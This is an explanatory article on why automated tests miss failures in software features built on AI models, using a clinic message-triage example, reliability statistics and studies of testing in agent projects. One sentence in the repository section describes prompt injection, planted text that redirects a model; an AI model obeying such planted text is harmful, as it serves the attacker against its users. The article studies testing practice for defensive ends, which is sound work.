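# Why automated tests miss failures in software features built on AI models, and how practitioners find them

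## Automated tests and features that depend on a model

An automated test is a short program that runs part of a larger program and checks the result. Software teams write hundreds or thousands of these tests and run the whole collection, called the test suite, whenever somebody changes the code. This practice developed around software whose behaviour programmers specify line by line. Many products now also contain model-dependent features, in which a model fitted to data helps decide the output, such as a spam filter or a chatbot that answers customers. These features can pass every test in the suite and still fail in use.

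### The usual tests

The smallest kind of automated test is the unit test, which checks one small piece of code in isolation. In *Testing Overview*, a chapter on testing at Google, Bender gives the example of a calculator test that subtracts 5 from 2 and compares the answer with −3. That comparison is an assertion, a statement that must hold for the test to pass. In many companies, a failed assertion blocks the new version until somebody deals with the failure.

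An integration test checks that a small group of units, often only two, works together, as Google (2021) explained on its testing blog. Two units can each work correctly alone but fail together, for instance if one writes dates with the day first and the other reads them with the month first. An end-to-end test runs the whole product, roughly as a user would. A regression test is any test, of any size, that a team reruns after a change to see whether something that worked has broken.

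Tests often replace a real component with a mock, a stand-in that returns a fixed answer, because the real component may be slow, expensive or hard to put into the rare state that the test needs. End-to-end tests typically use more real components, according to Google's *Larger Testing*. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) mock the language model itself because a mocked model answers instantly, costs nothing per call and gives the same reply every time. They warn that if every component in an integration test is a mock, the team learns very little about integration.

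Code coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. Statement coverage counts individual statements, and branch coverage counts the paths out of each "if". Kohl and colleagues report 96% coverage for a prototype assistant for drivers. It is easy to read too much into such a figure. Bender points out that executing a line doesn't verify that it worked, and even a test with no assertions can raise coverage.

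Programmers have good reason to trust automated tests. Bender reports that at one point in 2005, the team responsible for the server behind Google Search had to undo more than 80% of its releases because of bugs that affected users. The team's lead then required tests with all new code. Within a year the number of emergency releases had halved, although engineers were making more changes than ever. This is Google's own before-and-after account, with no comparison group, but the effect is large.

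### Classifiers, language models and test sets

A classifier is a model that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Rather than a programmer writing rules for it, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its labels agree, as far as possible, with the labels people gave to a large set of examples. A language model is trained on vast amounts of text and produces text in reply to a text input, called the prompt. In a product, the prompt usually combines fixed instructions from a developer with whatever the user typed. The harness is the code that builds the prompt, reads the reply and runs any tools the reply calls for, such as a calendar lookup or a database search. A developer who wants a classifier quickly can prompt a language model for a label.

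Developers score a model on a test set, a collection of examples with known answers that they keep out of training. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, followed this practice with text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians judged which messages described a hazard. The researchers used 570 messages to train their own classifiers and 710 to set the thresholds at which they raise an alarm, and kept another 2,000 for the final score.

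Only 165 of those 2,000 messages described a hazard. A program that marked every message harmless would be right almost 92% of the time but catch none of the hazards. Medical studies avoid this problem by reporting both sensitivity (the share of hazards caught) and specificity (the share of harmless messages marked harmless).

An assertion either passes or fails, but a test set produces a rate, and somebody has to decide whether that rate is good enough. Professional testers treat these as separate activities. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2022) from ISTQB, a body that certifies testers, defines the testing of a machine-learning model as a separate test level.

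### A clinic's inbox

Patients' messages to clinics arrive short, informal and full of errors, and a busy practice cannot read each one in time, according to *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026). Suppose that a clinic adds a feature that marks each message urgent or routine and alerts a nurse to the urgent ones. The fixed instructions tell a language model to answer "urgent" if a nurse should read the message within the hour, and "routine" otherwise. The harness is short:

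```
function handle(message, model):
    prompt = INSTRUCTIONS + message
    reply  = model.answer(prompt)
    label  = parse_label(reply)   # error unless "urgent" or "routine"
    if label == "urgent":
        alert_nurse(message)
    save(message, label)
    return label
```

A unit test with the model mocked might look like this:

```
test "an urgent label alerts the nurse":
    fake_model = mock that always returns "urgent"
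    handle("any text", fake_model)
    assert number_of_nurse_alerts == 1
```

And here is an integration test, which uses the real model and three canned messages:

```
test "messages get the right label":
    assert handle("I have severe chest pain and cannot
                   breathe properly.", real_model) == "urgent"
    assert handle("I would like to move my appointment
                   to Tuesday.", real_model) == "routine"
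    assert handle("Please renew my prescription for
                   hay fever tablets.", real_model) == "routine"
```

Both tests pass. Together they run every statement in `handle` and take both branches of its "if", so coverage is 100%. Then a patient with diabetes writes: "my sugar been sayin HI since last nite n im peein nonstop lol prob the cake". A home glucose meter shows HI when blood sugar is above the highest value it can measure, so this patient may need care at once. The model returns "routine". The harness parses the label and files the message correctly, and it alerts nobody.

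The unit test could not have caught this, because its mock returns "urgent" for any input and the test passes whatever the message says. The integration test used the real model, but only on three tidy messages written by the same people who wrote the test.

### What the two tests do catch

The clinic should still keep both tests. Suppose the model starts to reply "Urgent." with a capital and a full stop, and `parse_label` rejects it. Or suppose a colleague renames the label to "high priority" in one file but not the other, or the alert goes to a nurse who left in March. In each case the model has labelled the emergency correctly, but the patient still waits. Faults in parsing, routing and schemas (the agreed format of data passed between components) are ordinary code faults, and ordinary tests find them easily. A mock is the right tool for many of them because it can return the reply that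 triggers the fault on demand.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) makes a similar division. Its unit tests cover the code that builds prompts, fetches documents, processes replies and blocks forbidden content, and they run on every code change. Kohl and colleagues add checks that one user cannot reach another user's stored data, and that a tool receives the right parameters. In one of their tests, a driver writes in with a new phone number, and the test checks that the assistant called the tool for updating customer records with exactly that number, regardless of how it worded its reply. This is a sensible way to get a clear pass or fail from a feature that uses a language model, as long as what matters is an action with one correct form.

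### Why the slang message gets through

An automated test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is right. Arithmetic serves for the calculator, but the clinic's inbox requires a judgement about urgency, and there is no written specification for that. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, knew of no accepted standard for medical urgency outside emergency medicine, and they note that clinicians' ideas of an "urgent" message differ with specialty, experience and even location. They had to develop a six-level scale with a team of clinicians, and then worked out the level of most messages from what a clinician had told the patient to do. Even with the clinic's "within the hour" criterion, whoever labels the examples must still judge which messages are that urgent. Free-text replies are harder to check because several different answers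 may be acceptable, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. Testers have partial substitutes for a known right answer, such as checking that two wordings of one message get the same label.

Testers also can't try every input to a model. They can't try every pair of numbers on the calculator either, but it subtracts all of them with the same few instructions, so a correct answer for 2 and 5 is decent evidence about 3 and 7. A model's correct answer to one input is much weaker evidence about similar inputs. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with physicians on decisions such as whether a patient needs to be seen in person. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points on the same cases rewritten in more emotional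 or colloquial language.

Some of those rewrites may have changed the medical picture, so the researchers also looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average across all the kinds of rewrite, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed. The models were not the newest, a language model produced the rewrites, and the models tended to err towards too much care, which is the opposite of the clinic's failure, but the sensitivity to wording still carries over. Three passing examples are very few, and sampling arithmetic can show how many would be enough to settle the matter.

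Code coverage does not help with this. All the behaviour the clinic cares about depends on the single line `model.answer(prompt)`, and any message executes that line. Huo and colleagues note more generally that the usual coverage measures do not capture how such systems choose tools or reason through a task.

Outputs also vary between runs. Developers can turn down a language model's "temperature", which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, but even at zero the same prompt may produce slightly different replies. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) attributes this to factors such as hardware arithmetic and the way servers batch requests. For *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* (2024), Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues ran 150 invented messages to a kidney clinic through ChatGPT-4 twice. According to the review *Artificial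 intelligence in chronic kidney disease management*, the model sorted 93% of them correctly, with a kappa of 0.88 for consistency (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). That is good, but less consistent than a test suite requires of a component. An integration test on a borderline message could pass one day and fail the next with nothing changed. Engineers call such a test flaky, and Bender warns that they stop trusting a suite that wastes their time. Mocking the model makes the test reliable, but the test then no longer covers the model, which is the part that most needs testing.

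Teams usually rerun tests when code changes, but the behaviour of a model-dependent feature also depends on data, including the training examples, the wording of the prompt and any documents that the harness looks up. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, treat every change of model, setting or prompt as a new system under test. Providers of language models update them frequently, sometimes without explicit version numbers, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*. The clinic's feature could therefore start to behave differently without anyone at the clinic changing it, and no regression test would run.

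Finally, the messages patients write can change, for example when a new drug comes on the market or the clinic opens its inbox to teenagers. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs developers used to build or test a model and those it receives in use. It can build up slowly after release, or be there from the first day if the people who wrote the test messages don't write like the patients.

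Basu and colleagues measured a first-day gap of this sort. Besides their 2,000 real messages, they had 41 cases scripted by physicians, 27 of which were hazards. Colloquial language appeared in 19.5% of the scripted cases and 59.1% of the real messages. With each new message, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (neither is now its maker's newest model) a few similar messages that were already labelled. With these examples, both models caught all 27 scripted hazards. Of the 165 real hazards, Claude caught 36 (22%) and GPT-5.5 caught 43 (26%).

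The extra examples raised both models' scores on the scripted cases but lowered them on the real messages. A team that tested only on the scripted cases would have released the change as an improvement. The researchers suspect that colloquial messages made the retrieved examples less useful. That is plausible, but they did not isolate the effect of slang, and the two sets differed in other ways: the scripted cases were longer, used more abbreviations and contained a far higher share of hazards.

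## What a finite set of passing tests can show

Suppose the clinic replaces its three canned messages with 300 drawn at random from its own inbox. A nurse labels each one, and the feature agrees with the nurse on all 300. This is a much better test, but the feature will label many thousands more messages that nobody has checked, and it may get some of them wrong. The clinic can use the 300 passes to estimate an upper limit on the share that the feature gets wrong.

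### The rule of three

Call the failure rate p. One random message passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent messages all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper bound:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
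n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n        (since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, the first line of the derivation still works. For the clinic's 300 passing tests, the bound is 3/300, or 1%.

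| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 630,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The 95% means that a feature with a failure rate above 1% would pass all 300 tests less than one time in 20. The chance that this feature's rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what else the clinic knows about the feature.

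At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten failures a day. To claim that the rate is no higher than this, a team needs about 300,000 tests without a failure, or about 474,000 if one test fails. Estimating the rate itself takes far more tests. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that it takes about 10 million runs to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its size. Test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Tests can therefore miss a rare failure even if the test queries are exactly like the real ones.

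### Rare emergencies and small slices

The 1% bound covers all messages together, and nearly all of them are routine. The clinic most wants to know the feature's catch rate, or sensitivity, for urgent messages. Suppose the clinic labels 2,000 random messages, 20 of them are urgent, and the feature catches 19 of those. If it gets everything else right, its accuracy is 99.95%. But the catch rate is estimated from only 20 messages. Its 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 75%, which would mean missing one urgent message in four, to 99.9%.

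Even if the feature caught all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of emergencies. To lower that bound to 1%, the clinic would need to test about 300 urgent messages with no misses. If one message in a hundred is urgent, someone would have to read about 30,000 messages to find that many.

Small groups of users cause the same difficulty. A slice is a subgroup of inputs that a team scores separately, such as messages in Portuguese. If these make up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 messages contains one on average, but has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing none. The overall score would not show a high failure rate on Portuguese messages either. If the feature fails on 20% of them and 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 1.02%.

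A random sample would need about 300,000 messages to include 300 in Portuguese. Picking out the Portuguese messages first and sampling from those takes far less work. Doing this for each slice is called stratified sampling, and a team can still work out an overall failure rate by weighting each slice's rate by its share of traffic. This only works for slices that somebody has thought of and can identify. The clinic can filter messages by language, but its database has no field for worried patients who make jokes.

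### Outputs that vary between runs

So far each message has had one result, pass or fail, but a language model's outputs vary, which makes some tests flaky. A common remedy is to rerun a failing test automatically and accept it if any attempt passes. That is reasonable when the cause lies outside the product, such as a slow network in the test environment, but a model's variation is part of the product. If a feature fails 30% of the time on some message, a test that allows three attempts fails only when all three do, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. The test therefore passes about 97% of the time, while patients, who get one attempt, see the failure 30% of the time.

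Teams retry anyway because small failure rates in individual tests add up across a suite. If 100 independent tests each pass 99% of the time, all 100 pass together only 0.99^100 of the time, or about 37%. If any failure blocks a release, this suite will block nearly two releases in three on features that work 99% of the time.

A better approach is to run each test many times and compare the pass rate with a threshold. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the confidence interval includes the threshold. With a threshold of 85%, 45 passes in 50 runs is inconclusive, because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The same 90% pass rate over 200 runs is just enough for a pass. This approach is less misleading than a retry but costs more. Bhardwaj estimates that checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each costs $25,000 to $75,000 when each run is a long task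 for an expensive model. Labelling a short message costs a tiny fraction of that. In Bhardwaj's experiments, checking the results after every run and stopping as soon as they were decisive cut the number of runs by 78%.

However, repeated runs cannot replace different inputs. Running one message 300 times gives good evidence about that message but very little about any other. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment with 36 tasks and 13 repeats of each, or 468 runs for a given model and condition. Results within a task resembled one another, and the standard correction for this is to divide the number of runs by the design effect, here 1 + 12ρ, where ρ measures the resemblance. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes, so the 468 runs were equivalent to about 195 independent runs at best and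 38 at worst, hardly more than the number of tasks. Similarly, 300 test messages that a team made by rephrasing ten originals are much closer to ten tests than to 300.

### Why small declines go unseen

Teams also use test sets to check whether a new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version completes 80% of tasks correctly and the new one only 77%. The team scores each version on its own random sample of tasks and wants an 80% chance of detecting the decline. That chance is called the power of the test. The standard formula for the number of tasks per version is:

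```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03²
  ≈ 2,900
```

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The products in the second bracket measure how much each version's score varies by chance. The formula divides by the square of the decline, so detecting a decline half as large takes about four times as many tasks. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes only about 290 tasks per version, but detecting a fall of three points takes ten times as many. With 200 tasks per version, which many teams would consider a respectable test set, the chance of detecting the three-point fall is about 11%, so the team would usually see no significant difference and release the worse version.

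Scoring both versions on the same tasks makes a difference between them much easier to detect, because it removes the variation that comes from one version getting harder tasks than the other. Only the tasks on which the verdicts differ help show which version is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, gives the formula for the smallest detectable difference as (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n), where d is the share of tasks whose verdict differs and n is the number of shared tasks. If 6.5% of tasks change from pass to fail in the new version and 3.5% change from fail to pass, then d is 10% and the net fall is three points. To detect that fall, the team needs about 870 shared tasks, instead of 2,900 for each version.

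Even when two models are tested on the same tasks, many real test sets are too small to reliably detect a difference of a few points. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical test sets for language models, reports the smallest difference between two models that each set can reliably detect. This is 4.5 points for its set on referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists and 8.7 for another set, N2C2. A three-point decline would usually go unnoticed on either. Published rankings are similarly imprecise. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

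### Two arguments from 1993

Engineers of safety-critical software ran into these limits long before language models. In 1993 two papers argued that testing alone could not establish the very low failure rates that regulators wanted for aircraft, around one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That target isn't unreasonably strict, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

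In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours before its first failure. Waiting for that failure would take more than a million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They then considered whether a team could test less by fitting a curve to past failure rates, which fall as programmers fix bugs, and using it to predict later ones. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

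Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program survives another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so after a thousand hours without failure, the observer should give the program an even chance of surviving another thousand. To give it an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failure.

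Both calculations are sound, and few model-dependent features need a failure rate near one in a billion. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing falls to 16 days. The clinic's inbox is nearer to this case, since a model could label 300,000 old messages within days. But Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether an output is right often takes longer than producing it. If a clinician needs 30 seconds to label a message, 300,000 labels take 2,500 hours. For a feature like the clinic's, expert time is therefore the first limit on testing, even at targets far more modest than an aircraft's.

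### What can take the place of more tests

The clinic may know before testing that a similar feature has worked for years elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini's method can include such prior evidence, but they doubted that it could add much confidence. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects and there is no other information, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave an 8% chance of failure. They also showed that somebody who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe in those odds from the start. For model-dependent features, prior evidence is weaker still, because a new model or prompt may behave quite differently from the one with the good record.

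The clinic could also add redundancy by running two different models and alerting the nurse if either answers "urgent". If each model misses 5% of urgent messages and their misses are independent, both miss the same message only 0.25% of the time. But some messages are harder than others for any model. Suppose that a tenth of urgent messages are in heavy slang, and that each model independently misses half of those and none of the rest. Each model still misses 5% overall, but both miss the same message 2.5% of the time, ten times as often as if all their misses were independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found this kind of overlap in ordinary software. Programmers wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and on a million test inputs the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A second model may well be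 worth having, but the clinic would have to measure how often both miss the same message, which again requires a large sample of urgent messages.

A more recent reply is to sample more heavily where failures are likely. Kim and colleagues tested three small language models on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that failures cluster around particular values. On one problem, about 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b came when a certain fraction was 2/7. The researchers start with random versions of a problem, record which values turn up in the failures, and draw those values more often in the next round. They then give each failure less weight, in proportion to how much its values were over-sampled. If a value appears in 2% of ordinary inputs but in half of the sample, a failure on it counts as 0.02/0.5, or one twenty-fifth, of a failure.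 The result still estimates the ordinary failure rate, and in the best case the method needed 156 times fewer runs than plain random sampling. For another model and problem, it needed about 4 to 16 times fewer.

This answers the 1993 arguments where it applies. Kim and colleagues could list every version of each problem (about 100,000), and they knew the right answer to each and how often it should occur. The clinic has no such list of the messages patients might send.

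Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted output, which gives more information than recording whether it did so once. They then use the ten riskiest queries to extrapolate how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, most forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk, including 86% of those about misuse, their main test case. Forecasts this precise can warn developers of a risk, but they can't guarantee that a feature is safe.

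The remaining reply is to limit how much depends on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British guideline for nuclear power stations that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers must add separate protection. The clinic could have a nurse read every "routine" message by the end of the day, so that a missed emergency waits hours instead of a week. This seems the most dependable reply because it still works when the failure rate is poorly estimated.

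In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier message but said some readers had wrongly assumed that it set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made much more simulated testing possible, and that the doubt had shifted to whether the oracle and the program that runs the tests could be trusted.

### Random samples and chosen edge cases

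This arithmetic does not apply to tests chosen because they look difficult. Suppose testers write 200 awkward messages, with slang, typing errors and two problems in one text, and the feature fails on 60. This 30% failure rate does not estimate how often the feature fails in use, because nobody knows how often patients send such messages. If the feature passes all 200, the rule of three still gives no bound on its failure rate in use.

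Chosen edge cases (unusual inputs that ordinary examples seldom contain) still find faults faster than random samples do. If one message in 10,000 reports a meter that shows HI, a random sample of 1,000 will include one about 10% of the time, while a nurse who thinks of it can write one in a minute. Teams need both kinds of test and should report their scores separately. A single pass rate for 300 random messages and 200 awkward ones doesn't describe any real group of messages. The method of Kim and colleagues avoids this problem only because they know exactly how much they over-sampled each input.

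### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, which they are not if the messages come from ten talkative patients or from one week of a flu outbreak. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how misleading passing tests can be in the extreme case, where every test has the same result as the first and the later tests add no information. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would then pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999.

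They also modelled an assessor who is 5% confident that test results are positively correlated and always takes the most pessimistic view consistent with that belief. Passing tests raise this assessor's confidence in the software at first, but after enough of them it falls towards zero, because a very long clean record starts to look like a sign that the tests are too easy or that the oracle is missing failures. Another of their papers, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), adds that in some scenarios a clean record supports less confidence than a record with a few failures. These are deliberately worst cases, and most assessors would be less suspicious, but tests do sometimes pass because they check nothing.

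Reusing a test set causes a similar problem. If the clinic edits its prompt until all 300 messages pass, the passes partly reflect the editing, and the 1% bound no longer holds. The clinic needs a fresh sample of messages to calculate a valid bound.

This calculation also holds only if the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of them and raises no false alarms, 300 passing tests give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.25% instead of 1%. No number of passing tests can bound the rate of a type of failure that the oracle never detects. When another language model does the scoring, the choice of that model and the wording of its instructions add errors that extra test items do not average out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors calculated in the usual way were 53% to 70%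 too small in two applications.

Finally, the tests must come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. In Basu and colleagues' study, both models missed none of the 27 scripted hazards. If those hazards had been a random sample of real ones, this result would have put a 95% upper bound of about 11% on the share missed, but both models missed more than 70% of the real hazards.

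## What developers test today: code repositories, surveys and interviews

The sample sizes worked out above are useful only to a team that runs its model and scores the outputs, which few automated tests in open-source projects do. Most of the recent evidence concerns agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps and calls tools such as a web browser or a database. Developers often build agents on a framework, a library of ready-made parts for connecting a model to its tools.

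### Where the tests go

For *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 127,000 tests from 39 frameworks and 439 applications on GitHub. They read a random sample of 377 framework tests and 382 application tests and noted which part of the system each one checked. Only 18 of the framework tests (4.8%) and 19 of the application tests (5.0%) checked the model-driven part, in which a language model interprets a goal and decides what to do. About 1% of tests checked prompts. About 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests checked tools, parsers, databases and similar resources.

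The paper's headline figure is that over 70% of testing effort goes to parts with predictable behaviour. In the detailed results, the four most-tested kinds of component account for 65% in frameworks and 75.6% in applications. One of those four includes agents' outputs, so the share of tests that examine a model's work is probably somewhat above 5%, but it is still small.

Because these figures come from samples, a result of 18 out of 377 is compatible with a true share of 3% to 7%. Ten projects also contain about 70% of the application tests, and the researchers sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests, so the application figures mostly describe those ten.

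More seriously, Hasan and colleagues counted only functions in files whose names begin with "test_", so they may have missed scripts for evaluating a model that a team keeps elsewhere. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined the code, documentation and configuration of 157 open-source agent projects. They found conventional tests in 137 projects (87.3%) and ways to evaluate the agent's behaviour or simulate attacks on it in 78 (49.7%). In Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, some of these evaluations check whether the agent picks the expected sequence of tools. Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests with hostile inputs such as prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a web page or file to redirect the model.

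These results are consistent with each other. About half of the projects have some way to evaluate the model, but a project with one evaluation script counts the same as one with hundreds. Dai and colleagues also recorded only whether the scripts exist, not how often developers run them, and a script that is rarely run will catch few failures.

Older machine-learning projects seem to have tested their models more. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) examined the tests of 11 open-source projects in areas such as computer vision, language and recommendation. Developers tested 17 properties, but only 20% to 30% of them often, including correctness, consistency and efficiency. Bias and fairness reached 6% in recommendation systems, and security and privacy never rose above 2%. Tests commonly accepted any number close enough to the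 expected one, for example one that matched it to three decimal places. This works well for a model that outputs a probability, but text such as a paragraph of advice has no equivalent numerical tolerance.

Hasan and colleagues estimate that these earlier projects spent 24% to 30% of their testing effort on the model, compared with about 5% for agent projects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to agent developers, because much of the older testing took place around model training, whereas an agent developer usually rents a model that another company has trained. But agent developers do write the prompts, so the 1% figure for prompts is harder to excuse.

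### Why developers leave the model out

According to Hasan and colleagues, developers prefer to test parts whose inputs they can control and whose results they can easily interpret, and automated test systems are designed for tests that give the same result every time. When a test that calls a real model is flaky, developers often replace the model with a mock. Using a second language model to grade the first one's output is also slower and more expensive than running an ordinary unit test, which takes milliseconds, because the grader has to read the whole exchange. The researchers cite a price of nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations when the grader is a top reasoning model. These explanations are plausible, but they come from earlier literature and GitHub discussions, and the researchers did not interview the developers whose tests they read.

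Only 1.1% of the application tests, and none of the framework tests, used DeepEval, a library that sends outputs to a grader. Developers more often used a loose check, such as whether a reply contains a certain word. These checks allow for variation in wording, but they can also pass bad replies. In one test that Hasan and colleagues reproduce, an agent is told to call a tool twice and then answer "success" or "error". The test passes if the reply does not contain "error", so an empty reply would pass.

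In the ten most popular frameworks, 22.9% of tests checked that the code had called a mock in the expected way, compared with 9.1% in the other frameworks. The researchers found no other significant difference in testing technique between the two groups.

### The code that handles a model's replies

Leaving the model out of the test suite might be defensible if the tests thoroughly covered everything around it. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) checked whether tests do this in ten widely used open-source agents. They focused mainly on the part of the harness that depends on the model's output, meaning any statement that uses a value derived from a model's reply, or whose execution depends on such a value. In the clinic's `handle` function, this part includes parsing the label, deciding whether it is "urgent", alerting the nurse and saving the result, but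 not building the prompt.

A program traced these dependencies through each agent's code. On average, the dependent code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches, probably because it determines what an agent does with a reply. The researchers then ran the agents' own test suites and measured how much of the dependent code the tests executed.

They also calculated a mutation score, the share of deliberately inserted faults that a test suite detects. A tool makes one small change to the code and reruns the tests, and if a test that used to pass now fails, the suite has detected the fault. If the tool changes `label == "urgent"` to `label != "urgent"` in the clinic's code, the unit test detects the fault because the code no longer alerts the nurse. If the tool instead changes the saving line to `save(message, None)`, coverage is 100%, as it was with the first change, but both of the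 clinic's tests still pass because neither checks what the harness saved.

| Agent | Main use | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | Coding | 68.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | General assistant | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| OpenHands | Fixing software issues | 54.9% | 53.4% | 41.7% |
| Aider | Coding | 53.9% | 48.9% | 35.1% |
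| Browser Use | Controlling a browser | 28.3% | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing software issues | 44.8% | 44.2% | 24.1% |
| PR-Agent | Reviewing code | 27.1% | 25.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT Researcher | Writing research reports | 10.7% | 11.5% | 4.5% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| **Average** | | **44.3%** | **41.2%** | **33.6%** |

*All figures are for the code that depends on the model's output.*

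The suites missed about two-thirds of the inserted faults. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, so more coverage would help find them. Another 26% were in code that was tested, but the tests still passed, and only better assertions would catch those.

Coverage was similar across the agents' whole codebases, with average line coverage a little higher (49.5%) and branch coverage a little lower (36.8%). These projects test all their code thinly, including the code that turns a model's output into actions, so low coverage of the dependent code does not mean that developers single it out for neglect.

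The researchers also examined 700 decision points in the dependent code. Tests covered every outcome at 26% of them and no outcome at 50%. Coverage was best where the inputs follow a fixed format, as in tool calls, which have named fields that a developer can easily fill in. Tests covered every outcome at 38% of the decisions about tool calls, compared with 18% of those about recovering from errors and 14% of those about coordinating the agent's steps. A test of error recovery or coordination has to recreate a situation that normally builds up over several steps.

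Kimi Code shows that high coverage is possible. Like the other agents, it relies heavily on mocks in its tests, but its developers built reusable helpers that produce realistic fake replies, scripted sequences of replies, and fake servers for the agent to connect to. OpenClaw's developers assembled their mocks case by case, and Xiong and colleagues argue that this makes it laborious to reach unusual paths. The explanation is sensible, but it rests on comparing two projects, and OpenClaw has about five times as much code.

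Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester to see whether better tests would find real bugs. It uses a language model to write tests for dependent code and supplies the definitions the model needs to construct valid fake replies. They first tried it on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and that the projects' tests at the time could not detect. They gave HarnessTester the function or class to examine but no description of the bug. It found 43 of the bugs and missed 207, while the best general-purpose test generators found two.

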